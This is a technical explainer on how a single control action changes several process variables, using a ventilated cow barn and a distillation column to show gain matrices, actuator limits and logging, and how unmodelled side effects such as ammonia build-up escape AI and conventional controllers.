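# How one control action affects many process variables, and how side effects of AI control are detected

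## Process control and AI controllers: the basic terms

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps a physical process, such as a distillation column, a chemical reactor or the air in a building, near the conditions its operators want. Instruments measure the process, a controller compares the measurements with the wanted values, and valves, pumps, fans or heaters make the correction. The discipline took shape around 1920, according to *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023), a review of the methods used in industry. By then, ammonia plants and refineries had grown too large for the earlier practice of posting one operator at each valve.

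Adjusting a valve or a fan usually changes more than one thing. Sending more steam to a distillation column raises its temperature, but also changes its pressure, the purity of its products and the load on the boiler. Engineers have always had to write only a few of these quantities into the controller's goals. The omissions matter more when a computer has learned its own way of reaching the goals, because a learned rule can use any change in the plant that the goals do not penalise or forbid.

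### The control loop in a cow barn

Most of the difficulty appears in a small example from Skogestad (2026), *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*. Cows in a barn breathe out carbon dioxide and give off heat. A fan brings in outdoor air, which dilutes the carbon dioxide and, in cold weather, cools the barn. Carbon dioxide should stay below 1000 parts per million (ppm) and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C. One version of the barn has only the fan, and another also has a heater, which costs far more to run. Skogestad simulates the barn with conventional controllers, so replacing them with an AI controller is a thought experiment.

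Suppose more cows come in and the carbon dioxide concentration starts to rise. A sensor measures the concentration. The controller, a small computer, compares the reading with the limit and calculates a higher fan speed. The fan motor is the actuator, the device that physically carries out the command. More outdoor air enters and the concentration falls over some minutes. The sensor registers the fall, and the controller slows the fan. The sensor, controller, actuator and process form the control loop, and the return of the result to the controller is feedback.

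A process variable is any quantity that describes the state of the plant, whether or not anyone measures it. Many control engineers use the term more narrowly, for the output that a loop holds at its target. A manipulated variable is a quantity the controller can set. In the barn, these are fan speed and heater power. A controlled variable is a process variable that the controller has to hold at a value or within limits, here carbon dioxide and temperature. The set point is the target value for a controlled variable. Disturbances are outside influences that the controller cannot set, such as the weather or the number of cows. In the 2023 review, Skogestad defines control as the active use of the manipulated variables to counteract disturbances, so that the outputs stay close to their set points.

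Skogestad's barn model has one balance for carbon dioxide and one for heat. We add ammonia, a gas released by manure and urine that irritates the eyes and airways of cows and people. In this extended example, nobody measures ammonia, and it is not in the controller's objective or limits. An omitted variable is a process variable that matters to someone but is missing from both the objective and the limits.

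Unmeasured and omitted are different properties. If a barn has a humidity meter but no controller uses its reading, humidity is measured but omitted. A controller can also regulate a variable that has no sensor if software estimates it from other measurements. Ammonia has neither a sensor nor a place in the objective. The carbon dioxide limit gives the cows some protection from ammonia because the same airflow removes both gases. But the carbon dioxide comes from the animals and the ammonia from their waste on the floor, so in a half-empty barn with wet bedding, the carbon dioxide reading can be well below its limit while ammonia builds up.

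### Control layers

A refinery has far more control loops than the two or three that are enough for a barn. Its engineers arrange the decisions in layers that work at different speeds. The time scales below come from *Plantwide control* (Skogestad, 2000), a paper on how to choose what a chemical plant should control.

| Layer | Time scale | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory control | Seconds | Valve openings and pump speeds that hold flows, levels, pressures and temperatures |
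| Supervisory control | Minutes | Set points for the regulatory loops; which limit to hold at the moment |
| Local optimisation | An hour | The cheapest operating point for one part of the plant |
| Site-wide optimisation | A day | The best balance between the parts |
| Scheduling | Weeks | What to produce, and when |

Set points connect the layers. Each is a value that one layer calculates and the layer below must reach. For example, an optimiser might find that a column is most profitable at a certain product purity. The supervisory layer converts that purity into a temperature set point, and a regulatory loop moves the steam valve until the temperature matches. The optimiser usually minimises the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the products. Skogestad notes in the 2023 review that most plants have no automatic optimiser, so people do this work by hand or engineers build it into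 the control layers.

The arrangement depends on each layer responding much more slowly than the one below it. Engineers describe how fast a loop responds by its time constant, the time it needs to cover about 63 per cent of the way to a new set point. A simple loop covers 98 per cent after four time constants. Skogestad's rule of thumb is therefore that each layer's time constant should be at least four times that of the layer below, and preferably ten times. At a ratio of three or less, the layers begin to interact and resonate, and control gets worse. An AI system that changes set points faster than the loops below can settle may therefore upset a plant even if each set point is sensible on its own.

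### Three ways to calculate an action

PID control takes its name from its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The controller forms the error $e$, which is the set point minus the measurement, and calculates the manipulated variable $u$ as

$$u = u_0 + K_c\left(e + \frac{1}{\tau_I}\int e\,dt + \tau_D\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

Here $u_0$ is a starting value, and the engineer tunes $K_c$, $\tau_I$ and $\tau_D$. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the error accumulated so far, and the derivative term to the error's rate of change. In Skogestad's barn, the heater loop has a set point of 4 °C, a $K_c$ of 22 percentage points of heater power per degree and a $\tau_I$ of 350 seconds. If the barn sits at 3 °C, the proportional term contributes 22 points immediately, and the integral term adds another 22 for every 350 seconds the error lasts. Early controllers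 had only the proportional term and settled slightly off target until an operator corrected $u_0$ by hand; the integral term automates that correction. Process engineers seldom use the derivative term. A basic PID loop uses one measurement to adjust one manipulated variable, and its calculation leaves out everything else that variable affects.

Model predictive control, or MPC, handles many variables together. At each step a computer uses a mathematical model to predict how the controlled variables would respond to different sequences of actions. It selects the sequence with the lowest cost that keeps within the limits, carries out the first move, and repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. A common cost is

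$$J = \sum_k (y_k - y_{s,k})^T Q\,(y_k - y_{s,k}) + \Delta u_k^T R\,\Delta u_k$$

where $y_k$ stands for the predicted controlled variables at step $k$, $y_{s,k}$ for their set points and $\Delta u_k$ for the changes in the manipulated variables. The weights $Q$ and $R$ express how much a deviation matters compared with a large move. Refineries and petrochemical plants had made MPC common by the end of the 1980s, while other process industries adopted it more slowly than its advocates expected. Its price is the model, which somebody has to build and maintain. For the barn, Skogestad considers MPC needlessly complicated.

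Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the engineer's formula with trial and error. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how a learning program, called the agent, observes the state of the process, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training searches for a policy, a rule from states to actions, that maximises the expected sum $R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$, in which a factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) represents the process as a grid of temperatures and concentrations. In one cell, the action "high coolant" lowers the temperature from medium to low nine times in ten, and a disturbance keeps it at medium the other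 time. Over many such trials, often in a simulator, the agent learns which actions bring high rewards in each cell. A reward for the barn might subtract the cost of electricity and a penalty for each minute outside the carbon dioxide and temperature limits. Because this reward would have no term for ammonia, the agent would not learn to take ammonia into account, however many trials it ran.

RL also lacks some guarantees that control engineers are used to. Bloor and colleagues point out that standard formulations do not by themselves ensure that a controller reaches its set point without a lasting offset or that the loop remains stable. Variants with explicit constraints often satisfy them only on average, which is insufficient for most engineering systems, according to the survey. For example, a barn can be within its limits on average but far outside them on a particular night.

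### What the AI sets

In this report, an AI controller is one whose rule for choosing actions came from data or simulation. The term covers a trained reinforcement learning (RL) policy but not an ordinary PID loop. Model predictive control (MPC) is a borderline case because engineers often fit its model to plant data but write the objective and limits themselves.

An AI controller can act on the plant directly, with no other controller in between. In the barn, it would send the fan a speed and the heater a power level. It can instead send set points, such as a temperature of 8 °C, and leave a PID loop to adjust the heater. Bloor and colleagues report research of both kinds, including a design in which an RL agent schedules set points and an MPC system below it enforces the limits. In a mixed form, the AI adjusts the tuning numbers of a PID controller, which changes how hard the loop reacts,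 but doesn't choose any action or set point itself. The type of control affects where an engineer should look for consequences, because a direct command moves one known actuator, while a new set point moves all the actuators the lower loops need to reach it.

An advisory system displays a recommendation, such as running a fan faster, and the farmer accepts or ignores it. This gives the farmer time and a chance to object before anything changes. An accepted recommendation has the same physical consequences as an automatic command, however, and a farmer who accepts nearly all of them has in effect closed the loop.

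*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, separates passive AI systems that make recommendations from active systems that directly influence control. It urges caution with active systems because trouble can escalate before operators notice it. It advises plant owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to its non-AI controls. The guidance is voluntary, and human oversight would be limited in the barn because the farmer's screen shows carbon dioxide and temperature but not ammonia.

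### Side effects

A side effect is a change that the controller's action causes in a variable it was not meant to change. A change is a departure from the baseline, which is the course the analyst assumes the plant would have followed without the action. AI researchers often use the term more narrowly. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes side effects as unexpected and undesirable consequences of using models that ignore parts of the environment, and it treats some incompleteness as inevitable in any model. The wider definition suits a plant better because an experienced engineer may foresee an effect, or welcome it, even though it was not part of the action's purpose.

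On a bitterly cold night, the controller slows the fan to keep the barn warm. The cold is a disturbance, because it would have come whatever the controller did. If the fan belt also slips, so that the fan turns more slowly than commanded, the missing airflow is the result of an equipment fault, which a mechanic can repair. Carbon dioxide rises above 1000 ppm. In Skogestad's version with the heater, this is an accepted trade-off, because the design gives up the carbon dioxide limit on very cold days to keep the barn from freezing. Ammonia rises too. This is a side effect, because nobody weighed it against the warmth and it can happen even when every device works as designed. Replacing a part will not fix it, so the objective, the limits or the barn has to change.

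These causes can combine. For example, if a faulty carbon dioxide sensor reads too low, the controller runs the fan too slowly, which harms the cows. Whether an effect is a side effect or a trade-off depends on what people knew and agreed to, which cannot be determined from plant data alone. If a farmer learns about the ammonia and deliberately keeps the fan slow, the side effect becomes a trade-off, even though the cows breathe the same air.

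A side effect is not necessarily bad. When the controller speeds up the fan to remove carbon dioxide, the extra air also helps the cows by carrying off ammonia. It may stir a little dust in an empty corner, which is harmless. Slowing the fan lets ammonia build up, which is harmful if the concentration gets high enough. The side effect on ammonia can therefore be useful in the afternoon and harmful at night. *Be Considerate* (2021), a paper on RL agents with incomplete objectives, quotes an earlier remark by Amodei and colleagues that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

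The word "everyone" in that remark is difficult because a faster fan may help the cows but send more ammonia towards the neighbours. *Be Considerate* criticises methods that judge side effects only by what the agent will be able to do later. The barn example supports this criticism, because high ammonia harms the animals and the people who work there but doesn't stop the controller from setting the fan to any speed tomorrow.

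## From the AI's output to the actuator

An AI controller outputs a number, and each of the several pieces of software and machinery between that number and the fan or valve can change the command. To work out how the controller affected the ammonia in the barn, an engineer needs to know how much air the fan moved, which can differ a great deal from what the controller commanded.

### One command, step by step

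Neural networks in control systems often produce outputs between −1 and 1. Software converts such an output $a$ into engineering units:

$$u = u_{\min} + \frac{a+1}{2}\,(u_{\max}-u_{\min})$$

where $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the ends of the actuator's range. The table follows one command through a barn whose fan can deliver up to 40,000 cubic metres of air per hour (m³/h) and is delivering 20,000 when the command arrives. The figures are invented for illustration.

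| Step | What happens | Airflow (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Software converts the network's output of 0.6 | 32,000 |
| Clipping | Software cuts the value to the farmer's upper limit | 30,000 |
| Rate limit | The set point may rise by only 2,000 in a minute | 22,000 |
| Override | A frost-protection controller caps the airflow | 21,000 |
| Lower loop | A PID controller speeds up the fan until the flow meter shows the set point | 21,000 |

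The AI controller commanded 12,000 m³/h more air, but the barn got 1,000 m³/h more. A rate limit only delays a change, whereas the upper limit and the frost protection can prevent it for as long as they apply. Some rate limits are physical, and Skogestad gives the example of valves whose electric motors have a maximum speed. He notes that designers add other limits to keep one controller from sending another a set point it cannot handle.

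*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an RL agent that ran the chillers, which cool water for air conditioning, at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes the agent chose 12 values, some of them set points and others on–off commands. It considered only candidates within a permitted step of the previous action, and its actions had to satisfy 59 constraints. The building management system then made its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment. Engineers also made several changes during the trial to the software that turned the agent's actions into raw commands, so the same output may have had different physical results before and after a change.

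When the AI controls several components of a movement at once, clipping one component and leaving the rest changes the movement's direction as well as its size. *FreeSpeed* (2026), a paper on changing the speed of robot arms, describes a controller that clips each component separately to the range −1 to 1. When the researchers doubled the speed in simulation, 59.7 per cent of the commands had at least one component outside that range.

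A furnace could have the same problem. Suppose an AI controller commands 20 per cent more fuel and 20 per cent more air, but the fan can supply only 10 per cent more air. If the software clips only the air command, the fuel may not burn completely and the flue gas may contain carbon monoxide, even though the AI requested fuel and air in the right proportions. Reducing all the commands by the same factor avoids this. *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (2026), a study of heated fluids, uses this method for a row of heating segments whenever the largest command exceeds a threshold.

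### Cascade control

In cascade control, the output of one controller is the set point of another. Skogestad's example is a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators return some of the condensed top product, called reflux, to the column to make the product purer. A composition controller compares the purity with its target and sends a set point to a temperature controller. The temperature controller sends a set point to a flow controller, which moves the reflux valve. An AI controller could replace the composition controller and leave the other two in place.

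If the pressure ahead of the valve drops, the reflux flow falls. The flow controller opens the valve further within seconds, before the purity has changed much. It also compensates for differences between valves, so a valve that passes 50 per cent more liquid than expected per unit of opening still ends up at the right flow. In a worked example by Skogestad, a gain increase of this size only makes the loop faster, reducing its time constant from 4 seconds to 2.67.

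The disadvantage of stacking control layers is delay. Skogestad calculates that if a flow loop has a time constant of 10 seconds and each layer is ten times slower than the one below it, the top of four layers has a time constant of 2.7 hours. If an AI controller occupied that layer, the full effect of a new set point would take hours to appear. If its training data pair each command with measurements taken five minutes later, they capture only the very start of each response.

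### Valves that do not follow the command

An actuator saturates when it reaches the end of its range. If $u$ is the value the controller calculates, the applied value is

$$\tilde{u} = \min(u_{\max}, \max(u_{\min}, u))$$

A valve can lose much of its effect before it is fully open. *Empirical Process Control* (2021), a practical guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives the example of a pump whose available head, a measure of pressure, falls from 66 to 53 feet when the flow rises from 20 to 25 gallons a minute. Because the pump provides less pressure at higher flows, each further turn of the valve adds less flow. The guide recommends valves that are 30 to 70 per cent open in normal operation and warns that a process is very difficult to control if its valve has to be 90 to 100 per cent open.

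A dead band is a range in which the command can change without moving the actuator. In the guide's example, a valve passes 100 gallons a minute at 50 per cent open. After the operator opens it to 60 per cent and returns it to 50, it passes 105. Some dead bands are deliberate. Brian Sullivan's *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems*, also from AIChE (2020), notes that engineers trying to reduce valve wear sometimes set the band too wide. An AI controller that makes many small adjustments could then send a long series of commands that have no effect.

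Friction can also hold a valve still until the force on it is large enough. In one case from *Empirical Process Control*, a controller raises its output from 30 to 38 per cent before the valve moves. The valve then opens suddenly, and the flow jumps from 75 to 90 gallons a minute. The controller closes the valve again, which sticks at about 30 per cent, and the cycle repeats. According to Sullivan, the controller's output looks like a sawtooth on a chart and the flow looks like a square wave. In a learning program's data, this fault would appear as several commands with no effect, followed by a small one with a large effect.

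Many valves have a positioner, a small controller that measures the position of the valve stem and adjusts the air pressure until the position matches the command. A pneumatic actuator without a positioner applies pressure but cannot detect whether the valve reached the commanded position.

Saturation also disturbs the controller's own calculation, because the integral term keeps growing after the actuator reaches its limit. Engineers call this integral windup. On a very cold night, the barn's heater might run at 100 per cent for an hour while the barn stays 1 °C too cold. Without protection against windup, the calculated output rises by 22 percentage points every 350 seconds and reaches about 326 per cent. If the barn then warms to 1 °C above the set point and stays there, the output takes another 48 minutes to fall back to 100 per cent, and the heater runs at full power all that time even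 though the barn is too warm.

To prevent windup, Skogestad recommends feeding the difference between the applied and calculated outputs back into the integral term, which stops it from growing unchecked. A simpler remedy is to freeze the integral term whenever the output is clipped, as *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) does in a feedback controller for a language model. Windup can also occur when another controller overrides the first, or when a lower loop in a cascade saturates. An AI controller that uses the accumulated error as an input may have the same problem, because the accumulated error keeps growing while the controller's commands have no effect.

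### Recording an action that never took place

Bloor and colleagues explain that RL programs that learn from plant history need records of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the actions are recorded as commands, the records will include some actions that were never carried out.

In a hypothetical reactor, the cooling-water valve is 98 per cent open and the flow is proportional to the opening. The AI controller commands 10 per cent more flow, which would require an opening of 107.8 per cent. The valve stops at 100 per cent, so the flow rises by only about 2 per cent. If each extra per cent of flow cools the reactor by 0.5 °C, the temperature falls by about 1 °C. The record shows the commanded 10 per cent increase in flow, followed by a drop of 1 °C.

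A model trained on that record would estimate that each extra per cent of cooling water flow commanded cools the reactor by 0.1 °C, a fifth of the true effect. Suppose instead that half the records come from times when the valve was half open and the same command cooled the reactor by 5 °C. A straight-line model that ignores the valve position would then estimate 0.3 °C. To cool the reactor by 3 °C, a controller using this model would command 10 per cent more flow, and with the valve half open the temperature would fall by 5 °C. The model's estimates of side effects would be wrong in the same way. For example, if the extra water lowers the pressure for other equipment on the same main, the model would underestimate that effect because of the records from when the valve was nearly fully open.

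Recording commands can also defeat a safeguard against unfamiliar actions. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) explains that controllers trained on historical data can favour actions that are rare in those data, where their estimates are least reliable. Some methods therefore penalise such actions. But in a log of commands, a 10 per cent increase from a nearly open valve would look familiar, even though no such increase has ever occurred in the plant.

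More varied commands do not solve this problem, because a valve at its stop would give nearly the same flow whatever the command. Luo and colleagues had a related difficulty with data from the chillers' old rule-based controller, which had kept many settings constant. Their model learned to predict from the state alone, without using the actions. Part of their solution was to train only on data from the RL agent's exploration, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. That could help because the equipment carried out the agent's varied actions.

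Training a model on commands can make sense, because a controller acts by sending commands and must predict their effects. If the model also receives the valve position, it can learn that a command to open has little effect when the valve is already nearly open. But these predictions hold only while the path from command to valve stays the same. If engineers fit a larger valve or change the conversion software, the same commands will have different effects. Records of measured positions and flows remain useful for longer.

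A similar choice arises when a safety program replaces the AI's action with another one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes several ways to record the event. One pairs the proposed action with the reward for the executed action, so the proposed action is credited with a reward that a different action produced. Another records the executed action, which describes the plant correctly, but some learning algorithms are designed to learn only from actions chosen by their current policy. If the log contains both actions and the measured position, engineers can choose between these methods later.

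### Direct commands, set points and advice

With direct control, the AI has no lower loop to correct for a sticking valve or a drop in pressure. The command can also have the wrong sign. Operators' screens normally show 100 per cent for a fully open valve. But some valves open when they lose their signal and need a signal to close, so the control system or the positioner inverts the command, usually without the operator seeing it. Sullivan warns that a mistake in this inversion makes the loop unstable. An AI controller that bypassed the inversion would open the valve when it meant to close it.

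Van Niekerk, le Roux and Craig (2026), in *Artificial intelligence based learning methods for the automatic tuning*, acknowledge that other researchers make compelling arguments for direct AI control, but object that neural networks are hard to interpret and troubleshoot when something fails. In their design, the AI only tunes the PID controllers, and engineers disconnect it afterwards.

An AI that sends set points depends on the control loops below it, which may be in poor condition. A 2002 study cited by Van Niekerk and colleagues reported that up to 66 per cent of industrial control loops performed suboptimally and about 33 per cent ran in manual mode. In manual mode, a person sets the valve, so a new set point from the AI has no effect, though it may still appear in the log. Before connecting an AI controller, engineers can check what share of the time each loop is in service. Sullivan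 rates more than 90 per cent as good and less than 50 per cent as poor. The log should also show when the AI was not in control. In the chiller trials, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the agent handed control back to the existing rules when it had no safe action.

An operator may follow the AI's advice an hour late or make only half the change, so a list of recommendations is a poor record of actions. CISA and its partner agencies advise plants to log AI decisions under a separate identity from people and other machines, which helps investigators tell who or what made a change. They also warn that operators who rely on an AI system may overlook safety-related information that the system missed.

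### Software limits and safety interlocks

The upper limit on airflow in the barn is a setting in the control software. If the controller and a software limit on temperature use the same thermometer, both fail when that thermometer reads too high. People can also change a limit by accident. Sullivan describes override controllers wrongly configured to copy the current measurement as their set point whenever they are in manual mode, which replaces the protective limit with that measurement.

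A safety interlock is a separate system that forces the plant into a safe state whatever the controller commands. A typical one has its own pressure sensor, logic and valve to shut off the feed. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) makes the same distinction, defining a basic process control system as one that performs no safety instrumented function. Software limits are still useful as one of several layers of protection. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, includes requirements for using the control system as a layer of protection, next to requirements for preventing a single cause from disabling several protections at once (IEC, 2003).

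An interlock covers only the hazards engineers designed it for. Control Global's *The Safety Instrumented Function* quotes the standard's definition of a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state "with respect to a specific hazardous event". Engineers must identify that event, choose a measurement and a limit, and decide what the equipment should do. An AI controller can therefore keep a plant away from every interlock limit for months while a variable that no interlock covers gets steadily worse.

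Suppose the barn has an interlock that stops the fan when the temperature nears freezing. On a cold night it would work as designed, and ammonia would build up in the still air. A second interlock for ammonia would need a sensor, a limit and a safe response. The obvious response is to start the fan, which the first interlock prevents.

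## How one adjustment changes several variables

The frost and ammonia interlocks would conflict because the same stream of air carries heat, ammonia and carbon dioxide out of the barn. Any change in fan speed therefore affects all three. Simple balances of what enters and leaves the barn show how much each one changes.

### Three balances for one fan

Once the barn has settled, the air carries off carbon dioxide as fast as the cows breathe it out. If the cows produce $P$ cubic metres of the gas per hour and the airflow is $q$, the concentration inside exceeds the outdoor level by $P/q$. The same holds for ammonia, with an emission $E$ from the floor and none in the outdoor air. Heat leaves with the air and also through the walls. If $H$ is the heat released in the barn, $C$ the heat capacity of a cubic metre of air and $W$ the wall loss per degree, the carbon dioxide concentration $c$, ammonia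 concentration $a$ and temperature $T$ are

$$c = c_{\text{out}} + \frac{P}{q}, \qquad a = \frac{E}{q}, \qquad T = T_{\text{out}} + \frac{H}{Cq + W}$$

The first and third equations are the steady-state form of Skogestad's barn model, and the second extends it to ammonia. The figures below are illustrative. The outdoor air is at −5 °C and contains 420 ppm of carbon dioxide. The cows give off 10 m³ of carbon dioxide per hour and 40 kW of heat, and the floor releases 60 g of ammonia per hour. The heat capacity of air is 1.2 kJ per cubic metre per degree, and the walls lose 1 kW per degree.

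| Airflow (m³/h) | Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Ammonia (mg/m³) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 670 | 1.5 | −2.2 |
| 20,000 | 920 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 1420 | 6 | 4.2 |

Halving the airflow from 20,000 to 10,000 m³/h warms the barn by 4 °C, doubles the ammonia and pushes carbon dioxide past its limit of 1000 ppm. On this night no fan speed meets both the carbon dioxide limit and the 5 °C minimum temperature. Keeping carbon dioxide within its limit takes at least 17,200 m³/h, but the cows' heat can keep the barn at 5 °C only if the airflow is 9,000 m³/h or less. At 17,200 m³/h, a heater supplying 27.5 kW would keep the barn at 5 °C. Because heat is expensive, a controller that minimises cost would then hold the barn at exactly 1000 ppm and 5 °C, with ammonia at 3.5 mg/m³.

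The balances also show how much ammonia can build up in a half-empty barn. If half the cows leave and the floor releases as much ammonia as before, the controller cuts the airflow to 8,600 m³/h and the heater to about 19 kW. The farmer's screen still shows 1000 ppm and 5 °C, but ammonia has doubled to 7 mg/m³. Together, the first two balances give

$$a = \frac{E}{P}\,(c - c_{\text{out}})$$

so a limit on carbon dioxide also limits ammonia only while the ratio $E/P$ stays the same.

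The example uses a constant rate of ammonia emission. In a real barn, slower air over a wet floor would probably pick up less ammonia, so the concentration might rise by less than calculated here.

### The gain matrix

For small changes, engineers replace the curves with their slopes, which are the gains. At 20,000 m³/h, another 1,000 m³/h of air lowers carbon dioxide by 25 ppm, temperature by 0.23 °C and ammonia by 0.15 mg/m³. Another kilowatt from the heater raises the temperature by 0.13 °C and leaves the two gases alone. If $\Delta q$ is the change in airflow in thousands of m³/h and $\Delta h$ the change in heater power in kilowatts,

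$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta c\\ \Delta T\\ \Delta a\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}-25 & 0\\ -0.23 & 0.13\\ -0.15 & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\Delta q\\ \Delta h\end{bmatrix}$$

In general, $\Delta y = G\,\Delta u$, where the entry $g_{ij}$ of the gain matrix $G$ is the change in variable $i$ per unit change in manipulated variable $j$. Each column gives the effects of one actuator on all the variables, and each row gives the effects of all the actuators on one variable. If the controller reduces the fan's airflow by 2,000 m³/h and adds 5 kW of heat, carbon dioxide rises by 50 ppm, temperature by 1.1 °C and ammonia by 0.3 mg/m³.

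Shinskey's *Controlling Multivariable Processes* (1981) describes a steam boiler in which one adjustment strongly affects several variables. When users draw more steam, the pressure falls and the controller adds fuel to restore it. The extra fuel also makes the water level fall faster and leaves unburned fuel in the flue gas. Adding air would burn that fuel but would also upset the pressure in the furnace.

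When a variable is left out, the matrix has no row for it. Skogestad's matrix for the barn has rows for carbon dioxide and temperature but not for ammonia. Omitting ammonia shortens the arithmetic, but the fan still changes the ammonia level, and the other two rows do not show by how much.

*Steady State Gain Calculation*, a University of Maryland course exercise, computes gains for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a test problem. The plant has 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables. Three of the manipulated variables must control liquid levels, because otherwise a vessel would overflow or run dry and the plant would never reach a steady state. A program changes each of the other nine slightly, finds the new steady state, and divides the change in each measurement by the size of the step. The resulting matrix has a row for each of the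 41 measurements and a column for each of the nine variables changed, so the three that control levels are left out.

A companion exercise, *Steady State Screening Plant Wide Control Systems*, starts with 41 rows and all 12 columns. It drops the 19 measurements that come from analysers and those that inner cascade loops already control, leaving 12 rows. This is a sensible way to decide which loops to build, but an engineer looking for side effects also needs the 29 dropped rows and rows for quantities that no instrument measures.

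Restoring a row does not guarantee control over its variable. Shinskey points out that if a process has more outputs than manipulated variables, the excess outputs must remain uncontrolled. With a fan and a heater, the controller can hold at most two of the barn's three variables at chosen values. Those two cannot be carbon dioxide and ammonia, because their rows are proportional, so no combination of fan and heater lowers one gas without changing the other. An ammonia sensor and limit would still help, because the controller could run the fan fast enough to meet both gas limits. To lower ammonia alone, the farmer would need another way to act on it, such as cleaning the floor more often.

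### Pairing valves with variables

When each PID loop uses one valve to control one variable, engineers have to decide which valve controls which variable. A typical distillation column has five manipulated variables, and Shinskey counts 120 ways to pair them with five controlled variables. Many of these are plainly unsuitable, but choosing the best of the rest is hard because every loop disturbs the others.

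Bristol proposed a measure of this disturbance in 1966, the relative gain. *Multivariable Feedback Control*, a textbook by Skogestad and Ian Postlethwaite, derives it for two manipulated and two controlled variables:

$$y_1 = g_{11}u_1 + g_{12}u_2, \qquad y_2 = g_{21}u_1 + g_{22}u_2$$

Here all four variables are changes from the starting point, and a controller uses $u_1$ to control $y_1$. As long as $u_2$ stays fixed, the gain is $g_{11}$. If a second controller holds $y_2$ constant, it has to respond to every change in $u_1$ with $u_2 = -(g_{21}/g_{22})\,u_1$, and this response also changes $y_1$. The gain becomes $g_{11} - g_{12}g_{21}/g_{22}$. Dividing the first gain by the second gives the relative gain:

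$$\lambda_{11} = \frac{1}{1 - \dfrac{g_{12}\,g_{21}}{g_{11}\,g_{22}}}$$

When the relative gain is 1, the second loop does not affect the first. The relative gain array lists the relative gain for every possible pair, and each of its rows and columns adds up to 1. The textbook's simplest example is a soft drink that is 20 per cent sugar, made by mixing sugar and water. The relative gain for controlling the total flow is 0.2 with the sugar stream and 0.8 with the water stream. The water should therefore control the amount of drink, and the sugar should control its sweetness.

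A distillation column that makes very pure products is much harder to control. Skogestad and Morari (1988), in *LV-Control of a High-Purity Distillation Column*, studied one that splits an even mixture of two liquids. The lighter liquid makes up 99 per cent of the top product and 1 per cent of the bottom product. The manipulated variables are the reflux and the boilup, which is the vapour that a reboiler at the base sends up the column. With the light liquid's share of each product measured in multiples of the 1 per cent impurity, and the flows in multiples of the feed rate, the gain matrix is

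$$G = \begin{bmatrix}87.8 & -86.4\\ 108.2 & -109.6\end{bmatrix}$$

The first row of the gain matrix corresponds to the top product, and the first column corresponds to the reflux. The ratio $g_{12}g_{21}/(g_{11}g_{22})$ is 0.9715, so the relative gain $\lambda_{11} = 1/(1 - 0.9715)$ is about 35.

If the boilup stays fixed, increasing the reflux by 0.1 per cent of the feed rate raises the light liquid's share of the top product from 99.00 to 99.09 per cent. It also raises the light liquid's share of the bottom product from 1.00 to 1.11 per cent, making that product less pure. If a second controller adjusts the boilup to keep the bottom product at 1 per cent, the top product reaches only 99.0025 per cent.

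The top loop therefore has a gain of 2.5 when the bottom loop is working and 87.8 when it is not. The bottom loop stops working when an operator switches it to manual or its valve reaches a limit. A top controller tuned for the smaller gain would then overreact. An AI controller trained only on data from when both loops were working could also overreact, because it would have learned the smaller gain. The 35-fold difference applies once the column has settled. For rapid changes, Skogestad and Morari calculate a relative gain of about 3.

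Swapping the pairs, so that boilup controls the top product and reflux the bottom, gives a relative gain of −34.1. On its own, extra boilup makes the top product less pure. If a second controller adjusts the reflux to hold the bottom product steady, extra boilup makes the top product purer, so a top controller set up for one case would adjust boilup in the wrong direction in the other. McMillan, in *Ask the Automation Pros*, calls negative relative gains disastrous. The textbook advises engineers to avoid them and to prefer values close to 1. That leaves the original pairing, although, according to the textbook, values above 5 to 10 are a sign that a plant is fundamentally difficult to control.

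A good relative gain does not rule out side effects, because the array measures only two-way interaction. In the barn, the heater does not affect carbon dioxide, so the relative gain is 1 if the fan controls carbon dioxide and the heater controls temperature. A faster fan still cools the barn. The heater loop can compensate by using more power, but no loop corrects a change in ammonia, which the array does not include.

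### Combined moves

In the column, the effects of reflux and boilup nearly cancel, so the result of changing both depends on the direction of the change, meaning the proportion in which the two flows change. The table uses the gains above to estimate the effect of changing each flow by 0.1 per cent of the feed rate.

| Move | Light liquid in top product (percentage points) | Light liquid in bottom product (percentage points) |
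|---|---|---|
| Reflux up | +0.088 | +0.108 |
| Boilup up | −0.086 | −0.110 |
| Reflux up, boilup down | +0.174 | +0.218 |
| Both up | +0.0014 | −0.0014 |

The last two moves change the flows by the same amounts, but the first changes the products more than a hundred times as much as the second. Raising the reflux while cutting the boilup reduces the amount of top product that leaves the column. Half the feed is light liquid, and any of it that no longer leaves at the top has to leave at the bottom. Raising both flows together only circulates more liquid and vapour inside the column, which separates the mixture slightly better and makes both products a little purer.

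Singular values measure this dependence on direction. The largest and smallest are

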